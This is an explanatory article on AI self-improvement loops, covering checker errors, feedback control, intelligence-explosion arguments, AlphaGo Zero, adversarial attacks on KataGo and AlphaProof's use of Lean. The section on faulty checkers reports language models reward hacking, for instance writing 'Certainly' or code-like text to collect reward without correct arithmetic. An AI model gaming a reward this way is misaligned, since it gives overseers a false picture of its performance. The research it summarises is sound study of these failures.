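# Self-improvement loops, feedback control and synthetic data as sources of AI capability

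## What self-improvement, feedback control and synthetic data mean

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which a system produces outputs, some process scores or selects them, and the result changes the system. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a neural network, and its outputs may be game moves, proofs, programs or answers to questions. Synthetic data are training data that come from a model or simulator rather than from people or measurements of the world. In feedback control, an older branch of engineering, a controller measures how far something is from a target and acts on the difference. Engineers use the mathematics of control to determine when such a loop settles and when it becomes unstable.

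Research on such loops has grown quickly. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them dated from 2026. One motive for this research is that expert-written training data are scarce and expensive. Another, according to Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, is that human corrections may no longer teach a model much once it does a task about as well as the people correcting it.

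### The parts of a loop

In every self-improvement loop, something produces candidates, something checks them, and the outcome changes whatever produced them. One full pass is called a round. For example, suppose a woman has forgotten the four-digit codes to some old padlocks. She tries a code, the lock opens or stays shut, and she remembers what worked. If two locks open on birthdays, she will try birthdays earlier on the third.

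Her search space, the set of all candidates she could produce, holds 10,000 codes. Her policy is the probability she gives each code, which is high for birthdays and close to zero for 7093. The lock is the checker, and it returns a reward of 1 if it opens and 0 if it stays shut. A language model has the same parts on a far larger scale. Its search space is every text it could write, and its checker may be an answer key, a set of tests for a program, or another model. A checker that is a learned model is called a judge, and it can make systematic errors. Yang and colleagues count a loop as self-improvement even if it contains outside checkers or teacher models, as long as it runs round after round without people labelling or correcting the data.

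Pass@1 is the share of problems a policy solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a policy with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, because 0.8^16 is about 0.03.

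Pass@1 alone can hide how much a self-improvement loop has to learn from. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 20%, and so does a model that always solves the same 20% of problems and never solves the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model reaches 97% and the second stays at 20%, so a loop has a great deal to learn from with the first model and nothing with the second.

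The simplest way to change the model is to discard the answers that fail the check and train it to imitate the rest. Reinforcement learning makes finer adjustments, raising the probability of answers that score above the average for their problem and lowering the probability of those that score below it.

### How a system can learn from its own outputs

If a model wrote the data, it is hard to see what the data could teach it. The objection has an exact form in the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Write X for the part of the world the model should learn about, D for the data, and Z for the trained model. If training draws on D and on random numbers, but on nothing else connected with X, then

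I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Processing can lose information about the world and cannot add any. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that trains on its own outputs with no outside check. From one round to the next its information about X can only stay level or fall, and in practice it falls, because each round sees a finite sample. They watched something similar happen to a judge that they retrained repeatedly on its own verdicts. The answers it graded stayed the same, yet it became stricter every round until it rejected nearly everything. Model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over generations of training on model output, is the best-known case.

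The inequality applies only if nothing from outside enters the loop. Let S be the signal from an outside checker. Li and colleagues show that the bound for the next model then becomes

I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; S | current model),

and the added term is whatever the check reveals about X beyond what the model already holds. In the padlock example, a lock that stays shut rules out one code in 10,000, and a lock that opens settles its code completely. That knowledge was never in the woman's head. Her guesses contained no information about the lock, but they gave it something to accept or refuse. Li and colleagues describe the division of labour in the same way: random sampling explores, and the signal selects. The signal must also stay put. If the checker drifts along with the model, the added term shrinks and the loop closes again.

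Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) give a different reply in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, one that needs no outside signal. They accept that a model cannot create information it lacks, but argue that it may hold knowledge it has difficulty retrieving. They start from the premise that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the most probable answer under a language model is computationally intractable in the worst case, whereas computing the probability of a given answer is easy. So they drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. On many of the combinations of seven models and six tasks they tried, this beat the usual method of choosing the most probable next word at every step. Training the model on the selected answers then built some of the gain into the model. They call this sharpening, a term that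 also fits any training that makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already give occasionally.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the further example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by classical measures the trained network contains almost no information, even though it is large and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know the best move in every position from the rules, whereas a learner with limited computing power has to work the moves out and learns something new by doing so. Their proposed measure, epiplexity, counts the structure that a computationally limited observer can extract from data, and computation can increase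 it.

These replies apply more strongly in some domains than in others. The rules of a board game or the axioms of mathematics fix a vast number of consequences, so computation alone can keep producing new results for a long time. But the effect of an untested drug does not follow from any rules a model has, and more thinking will not supply it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper sceptical of self-improvement, likewise argues that extra computation can improve access to what the data contain, but that information about an outside mechanism has to come from observation, intervention or independent verification.

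### What a checker does to the share of right answers

A mediocre checker can still improve a model substantially. Suppose the model that is right 20% of the time is paired with a checker that passes every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker keeps 20 right and 8 wrong, so 71% of the kept answers are right. If training then makes the model as accurate as the kept answers, its next 100 answers will contain about 71 right and 29 wrong. The checker will keep all 71 right answers and about 3 wrong ones, so 96% of the kept answers will be right.

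Right answers pass the checker ten times as often as wrong ones, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by ten, from 1:4 to 10:4 to 100:4. Any checker that passes right answers more often than wrong ones multiplies the odds by more than one, so they keep rising with each round.

The result changes if the checker has a blind spot. Suppose 20% of the answers are right, as before, and another 10% contain one kind of error that the checker always accepts. Filtering removes the other errors round by round, but answers with this error pass as often as right answers do. The ratio therefore stays at two right answers for every one with this error, so accuracy rises to 67% and stays there.

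| Share of right answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes 10% of all wrong answers | 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Same checker, but it always passes one kind of error (10% of answers at the start) | 20% | 54% | 65% | 66.5% | 67% |
| Model is never right | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows the other way the loop can stall. If the model never produces a right answer, even a perfect checker has none to keep. A very low success rate is nearly as bad, because if one answer in a million is right, the loop needs about a million candidates for each success.

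Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived similar behaviour for reinforcement learning with a checker that errs at random. The direction of learning depends on J, the rate at which right answers pass minus the rate at which wrong ones pass. Accuracy rises if J is above zero, drifts if J is zero and falls if J is negative. When they trained a small language model to write Python under artificial noise, the direction of learning reversed at the predicted point. Their equations also reproduce the bottom row of the table, since a model with no chance of a right answer stays at zero accuracy. They predict one effect that the table leaves out, which is that among several right ways to answer, the one that starts out most probable crowds out the others.

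In theory, random errors with J above zero only slow training. Real training runs have limited budgets, so the errors also lower accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, reports that at J = 0.3 the models of Rad and colleagues ended with scores of 14.6 and 16.0, against 20.8 with a clean checker. But in an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review covers, a model trained with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. A different model collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of the questions were wrong.

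Blind spots do more damage than the 67% example suggests. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimal numbers and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker:

- When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every answer earned the reward by about the fiftieth training step. The reward no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones, and learning stopped short.
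- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word, went on doing mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off at a pass@1 of 64.3%.
- When the magic word was "python", the model took to writing code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output. Pass@1 ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker.

The filtering arithmetic does not account for that last outcome because it treats answers as fixed items, whereas a model learns ways of answering. Training reinforces a trick that is rewarded every time more than honest calculation, which is rewarded only when the sum comes out right. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended on how much more reward the trick received than ordinary answers, and how often the model happened to produce it early in training. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the result.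 A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause the same harm.

Faults that researchers plant may be worse than those that occur naturally. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training against real test suites that let some faulty programs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs held steady or shrank in all three model families. Even so, close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to real bugs, and these clustered in particular tasks, which an average over the whole suite does not show.

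### Negative feedback and the size of the correction

A checker measures performance, and the loop acts on the measurement. Engineers have long studied what happens when the action is too strong or comes too late. A thermostat is the standard example. Let x(t) be the temperature at step t, and let the controller correct a fraction k of the remaining error at every step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(target − x(t)).

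This is negative feedback, because the system acts on the error to shrink it. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks towards zero if k is between 0 and 2, and grows if k is above 2. If a room is at 10 degrees and the target is 20, then with k = 0.5 the temperature goes to 15, 17.5 and 18.75. With k = 1.5 it goes to 25, 17.5 and 21.25, overshooting each time but still settling towards 20. With k = 2.5 it goes to 35, −2.5 and 53.75, and each correction leaves the room further from the target.

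Delay narrows the safe range. If the controller acts on a reading one step old, the loop settles only for k between 0 and 1. A setting of 1.5, which was safe without the delay, now sends the room to 25, 40, 32.5, 2.5 and −16.25, in ever wider swings.

Training a neural network is also a series of corrections, and the size of each update acts much like k. For the simplest kind of training problem, a single number with a bowl-shaped error curve, the equation is identical. A false reading, like the checker's blind spot, is a separate problem that no choice of k can fix. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, the room settles three degrees too cold.

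### Positive feedback and the idea of an intelligence explosion

In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. Suppose an improvement of size d leads to another of size gd, which leads to another of size g²d, and so on. The total is d + gd + g²d + …, which equals d/(1 − g) when g is below 1. This is twice the first gain at g = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. When g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the formula, such as a shortage of energy, stops it.

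The statistician I. J. Good connected this with machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the assumption the argument depends on, which he named the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to gains of 5% and then 2.5%. Here g is 0.5, and the gains add up to 20% if the pattern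 continues.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Here g corresponds to the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off, as it should when g is below 1. At the last stage the number reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after growing about 16,000-fold. The growth was slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the number had reached 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

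Yudkowsky gave arguments for both sides of the threshold and did not offer the pile as evidence about AI. Many search problems need exponentially more work for each step in performance, which would put g well below 1. But human ancestors do not seem to have needed exponentially more natural selection for each advance in their mental abilities, which suggests a higher g. Neither argument provides a measurement of g for any actual AI system.

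*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave the idea its most exact form. It described a program that begins with axioms about its hardware, its surroundings, its own code and a utility function, the formula for what counts as success. While one part of the program deals with the world, another searches for a rewrite of the code and a proof that switching to it now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for something better, so a rewrite that passes is more than a short-term gain. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and even a working one would have to pass over every improvement it could not prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove, and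 limits of time and memory rule out many more proofs.

Most loops are much more modest than the one Good had in mind. Recursive self-improvement means that the improved system is also better at making further improvements, and a program that improves at Go does not thereby get better at designing Go programs. Chen and colleagues also divide the field by how improvement is checked. Bounded improvement is measured against a fixed outside checker, so it converges and people can evaluate it. Open-ended loops also change the standard or machinery by which they judge improvement. A loop can be recursive without being open-ended in this sense. The Gödel machine, for example, may rewrite its own means of improvement, but it must first prove that each rewrite is useful under the utility function it already has. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey concern bounded improvement, mostly with an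 automatic score and people who audit the results. In practice, the closest thing to Good's case is using AI systems to do AI research.

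## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go from games against itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Players capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, starting from random play and given only the rules.

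### One round of the loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position s and the last few moves as input and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for every move. The other output, v, predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from 1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

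Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores how the game might continue. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not seen before. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move on the way there. At each step along the line, the simulation takes the move a with the highest score:

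score(a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, from the point of view of the player making it. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move. N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have taken the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far, while the second favours moves that have a high probability from the network but that simulations have seldom taken.

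For example, suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position. The network preferred move A, but the simulations through move B have gone better:

| Move | Network's probability P | Average value Q | Visits N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 29 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |
| B | 10% | 0.30 | 71 | 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 |
| C | 0.2% | none yet, counts as 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 |

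The next simulation therefore takes B. When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If the search stopped here, π would give B 71% and A 29%, whereas the network gave B 10% and A 60%. The program picks its move according to π, then searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

Every position in the game then becomes a training example, with π as the target for p and the actual result z as the target for v. The result z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

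loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted winner. The second is a sum over all moves a and is smallest when p equals π, so minimising it moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The third is a small penalty on large parameter values, with λ set to 0.0001, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

The program played 25,000 games per round. A new network took over as the player only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in 50.

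### Why search improves the policy

The network produces its move probabilities without trying out any moves, and search tests them by playing ahead. If a promising move loses five stones three turns later, the network may overrate the move at first but can evaluate the position more accurately once the stones are gone. Simulations that reach such positions lower the move's average value. Near the end of a game, some simulations reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. The network can therefore learn to evaluate late positions first, then the positions that lead to them, and so on back towards the opening.

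Search improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough, a condition that Trudeau and Bowling (2023) state explicitly in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. The rules determine the result of a finished game exactly, but most positions inside the search are unfinished, so the network has to estimate their values and can make systematic errors. The network also has less to learn from for estimating values than for choosing moves, because a game yields a separate π for every position but only one result, which all its positions share.

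The trained network narrows the next search. Black has 361 possible first moves and White has 360 replies, so there are about 130,000 two-move openings. A search of 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used in training, cannot cover them all. But a trained network puts nearly all its probability on a few moves. In the example, move C would score only 0.08 even after 1,600 simulations, so the search would never try it as long as B's average stayed near 0.3. The simulations instead go deeper into the likely moves, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

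Narrowing the search can also make it miss a good move, so during self-play Silver and colleagues replaced a quarter of the network's probability for each move at the current position with random noise. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them. After that, it always took the most visited move.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

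The first version trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After three hours it played like a human beginner, concentrating on capturing stones. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It mastered ladders, a zigzag capturing sequence that people learn early, only much later. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the 2016 match and won 100 games to 0.

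AlphaGo Zero reached that score partly through self-play and partly through a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of starting to train.

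They then trained a larger network for 40 days, over 29 million games. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Without search, playing the move with the highest probability, the network was rated 3,055. Search therefore added over 2,000 Elo points, a gap at which the weaker player would win about one game in 200,000. The network alone was still almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had used search to beat the European champion, so training had built much of the benefit of searching into the network.

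### Expert iteration and other games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) described the general form of this loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. The network is a fast apprentice that learns to imitate a slow, strong expert, the tree search. The expert then uses the apprentice to search better. Because the expert improves every round, the apprentice can keep learning past the point where it would have matched a fixed expert.

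They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It learned better than REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a network directly from the results of its games, without a search to imitate. The final program also beat MoHex 1.0, an earlier program from a championship-winning line. In principle, any procedure that turns extra computing time into better answers can serve as the expert. DeepMind's AlphaProof later used a similar loop to search for mathematical proofs.

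AlphaZero, the next program in DeepMind's series, applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and reached superhuman play in all three. Little in the method was specific to Go. Silver and colleagues listed the parts that would have to change for another game: the rules and scoring, the shape of the board in the network's input, and the use of symmetry, since a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected.

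All these games share features that many other tasks lack. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, points to Go's deterministic rules and its single reward at the end, a win or a loss. Because the rules are exact, the program can compute the position after any sequence of moves, and what works in simulation works in a real game. The rules also settle who won, so the final result contains no errors that the program could learn to exploit. Each simulation also takes little computation. If the games in the three-day run averaged 200 moves, the program ran roughly 1.6 trillion simulations.

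Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game, so the results would not show which moves were better. A program that plays itself has an opponent that improves at the same rate, so neither side wins every time.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains the same way as AlphaZero. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

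It is much easier to beat KataGo with a program trained only for that purpose. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such programs in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. These attackers learned much as AlphaZero does, but they played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of themselves. An untrained attacker would have lost nearly every game against KataGo at full strength, so training started with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

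Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple extra rule stopped it. Their second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 visits per move. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

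According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger just one move before the capture. More search helps only a little. With 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The trick worked even when the bot had a head start of nine stones.

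Self-play can leave such a gap because both players share it. If both rate an endangered ring of this kind as safe, the opponent does not attack it, the ring survives, and the result reinforces the network's error. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Trudeau and Bowling point out that AlphaZero trains only on positions from its own games and deliberately varies its moves only near the start. When they began some games from positions stored during earlier ones, the program learned faster at Connect Four and at Go on a small board. They measured its playing strength but not its resistance to attack.

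### Attempts to close the gap

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions containing such rings. The second was to train KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. The third was to build a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's original network works up from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be the cause of the weakness.

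The first two defences worked well against the attackers that KataGo had trained on. None of the three held up against a newly trained attacker:

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Self-play from ring positions, attacked with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
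| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The trick in the second row leads KataGo to give away two stones, and KataGo cannot take one back in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The other attackers all used variations on the ring. People barely notice the differences between these variations, but what KataGo had learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next.

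The defences did make attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 visits per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. Playing only against an opponent with the same strength and habits may give a program little incentive to explore.

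Later work has not settled whether the gap can be closed. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of network and cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% in games that began with a ring on the board. But they trained this network on human games and did not train a new attacker against it, which is the test that the earlier defences failed. KataGo has since released a transformer network. AI Sensei, which uses KataGo to analyse players' games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights with it but gives no results against ring attacks.

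In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can still beat the best Go programs by pretending to play badly, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported the remark, but Ke did not present test games or say which program version had lost, so it is unclear whether the newest networks share the weakness.

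## AlphaProof: learning to prove theorems with a proof checker

A program called a proof checker can determine whether a mathematical proof is correct as definitively as the rules of Go determine who won a game. The proof must be written in a formal language that a computer can read, such as Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with a language model and the AlphaZero method. In 2024 it was the core of the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

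### How Lean checks a proof

This Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : ℕ) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  use m + n
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

Everything before the word "by" is the statement that if a = 2m (assumption ha) and b = 2n (assumption hb), then a + b = 2k for some k. The proof consists of three tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. The first, "use m + n", sets k to m + n, which leaves a + b = 2(m + n). Next, "rw" uses the assumptions to rewrite a and b, giving 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and "ring" proves this by ordinary algebra. If the proof had used m instead, the equation left for "ring" would have been 2m + 2n = 2m, and Lean would have reported an error.

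Some tactics are long programs that may contain bugs. But every tactic must produce a complete chain of elementary logical steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step. A faulty tactic therefore normally leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says Lean has a good track record, though he expects people to find some bugs as AI systems use it in new areas.

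A proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so training has almost no checker errors to exploit. Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers as the strongest signal a self-improvement loop can use and a model's self-assessment as the weakest. They observe that demonstrated improvement follows the same order.

### Making millions of problems

A prover needs statements to prove, and people have written few of them in Lean, whereas AlphaGo Zero could start every game from an empty board. DeepMind's team therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the team started with around one million informal problems. The resulting set held 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025).

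The translations did not have to be faithful. If the translator drops a condition, the result is a different and perhaps false statement, but Lean can still check a proof or disproof of it, and the prover can learn from either.

AlphaProof also had more help from people than AlphaGo Zero did. According to the supplement to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), its 3-billion-parameter network first trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of words or code), then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. Reinforcement learning started only after that, and Mathlib steps still made up 10% of the training data.

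### One round of the loop

AlphaProof treats a proof as a game in which each move is a tactic and each position is what remains to be proved. A Go player has at most 361 moves, but a tactic can contain any mathematical expression, so nobody could list every possible tactic. The network therefore writes tactics as text, and a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's samples six at a time.

Some tactics split a goal into parts. A proof by induction, for example, has to cover the number zero and the step from each number to the next. A proof that completes only the easy part is worthless, so the search scores a split by its hardest part, according to domrigby's *AlphaProof Paper*, which draws on a blog post by one of AlphaProof's developers.

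A finished proof can be very short. One of the problems Hubert and colleagues print, from the 2020 IMO, asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

whenever a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. AlphaProof's proof has two steps. It takes a standard inequality between weighted averages from Mathlib, then passes it to an automatic tactic for inequalities, along with four facts about cubes as hints.

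The rest of the loop is expert iteration, with Lean in place of the rules of Go. The network trains on the steps of every proof that Lean accepts.

Any of the program's 80 million statements may be false, so it spends half its attempts on disproofs. A first attempt at a problem gets 250 simulations, and each failure raises the allowance by 17%, up to a maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures. When choosing what to try next, the program gives a weight of 1 to problems labelled "interesting", 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to those it has fully proved and 0 to those it has disproved. Most of the computing time therefore goes to problems the program can still learn from.

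### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof could not at first solve the hardest Olympiad problems, so it had no proofs of them to learn from. To address this, DeepMind's team used test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the network further on one particular problem while trying to solve that problem.

AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, up to millions. Examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in an interview, summarised in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), include proving the statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. The prover then runs its usual loop on these variants. It can solve some of them from the start, and what it learns from those helps it solve others and, eventually, possibly the original. Nobody has to know which variants are true or how to prove them, because Lean checks every attempt.

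Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on a collection of past IMO problems in Lean. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and a TPU-day is one chip working for a day:

| Computing time per problem | Training on variants | Algebra solved | Number theory solved | Combinatorics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | No | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | No | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
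| 50 TPU-days | Yes | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Yes | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The variants helped most in algebra. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, 360,000 times as much computing time raised the share of solved problems by only nine percentage points. The table does not show how much of the gain came from the variants and how much from the extra computing time, because it has no result for plain search with 50 TPU-days.

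### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each. People translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions" with a certain property. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro produced hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python programs, and the right one was always among them.

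AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while some of the programs' solutions took up to three days.

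### AlphaGeometry: facts first, problems afterwards

AlphaProof starts with problems and looks for proofs, but often fails to find them. AlphaGeometry gets its training data by working in the opposite direction. It draws a random figure, and a deduction program derives every fact it can about the figure from the rules of geometry. Any of these facts can serve as a theorem. The program finds the proof by tracing the fact back through the deductions and keeping only what the fact depends on.

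Suppose the figure is a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and M is the midpoint of BC. The deduction program finds that triangles ABM and ACM have the same side lengths, so they have the same shape and the angles at B and C are equal. The theorem "if AB = AC, then the angles at B and C are equal" does not mention M, but this proof depends on it. The traced proof therefore also teaches the language model to add helpful points to a figure, which the deduction program cannot do. When the deduction program gets stuck on a new problem, the model suggests a point and the deductions continue. On the 2024 problem, the model proposed a point E that made a right angle with two points of the figure, which created the similar triangles that the proof needed. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language.

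With this method every synthetic problem comes with a proof, so no computing time goes into failed searches. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaGeometry 2, with about ten times as much synthetic training data and a much faster deduction program, solved 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for the first version. But the method needs a domain in which a program can derive most of the interesting facts from a random starting point, which is possible in geometry with points, lines and circles but not in most of mathematics.

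### Provers and AI proofs in 2025 and 2026

Other teams trained provers with Lean. The lecture slides of Harvard CS 2824 describe DeepSeek-Prover V2, in which a general reasoning model outlines a proof and leaves gaps marked with the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then fills each gap separately. This makes much longer proofs possible, including one of about 280 lines for a problem from the 1992 IMO. DeepMind later built AlphaProof Nexus, and a team member wrote on Backlist that it had solved nine Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open.

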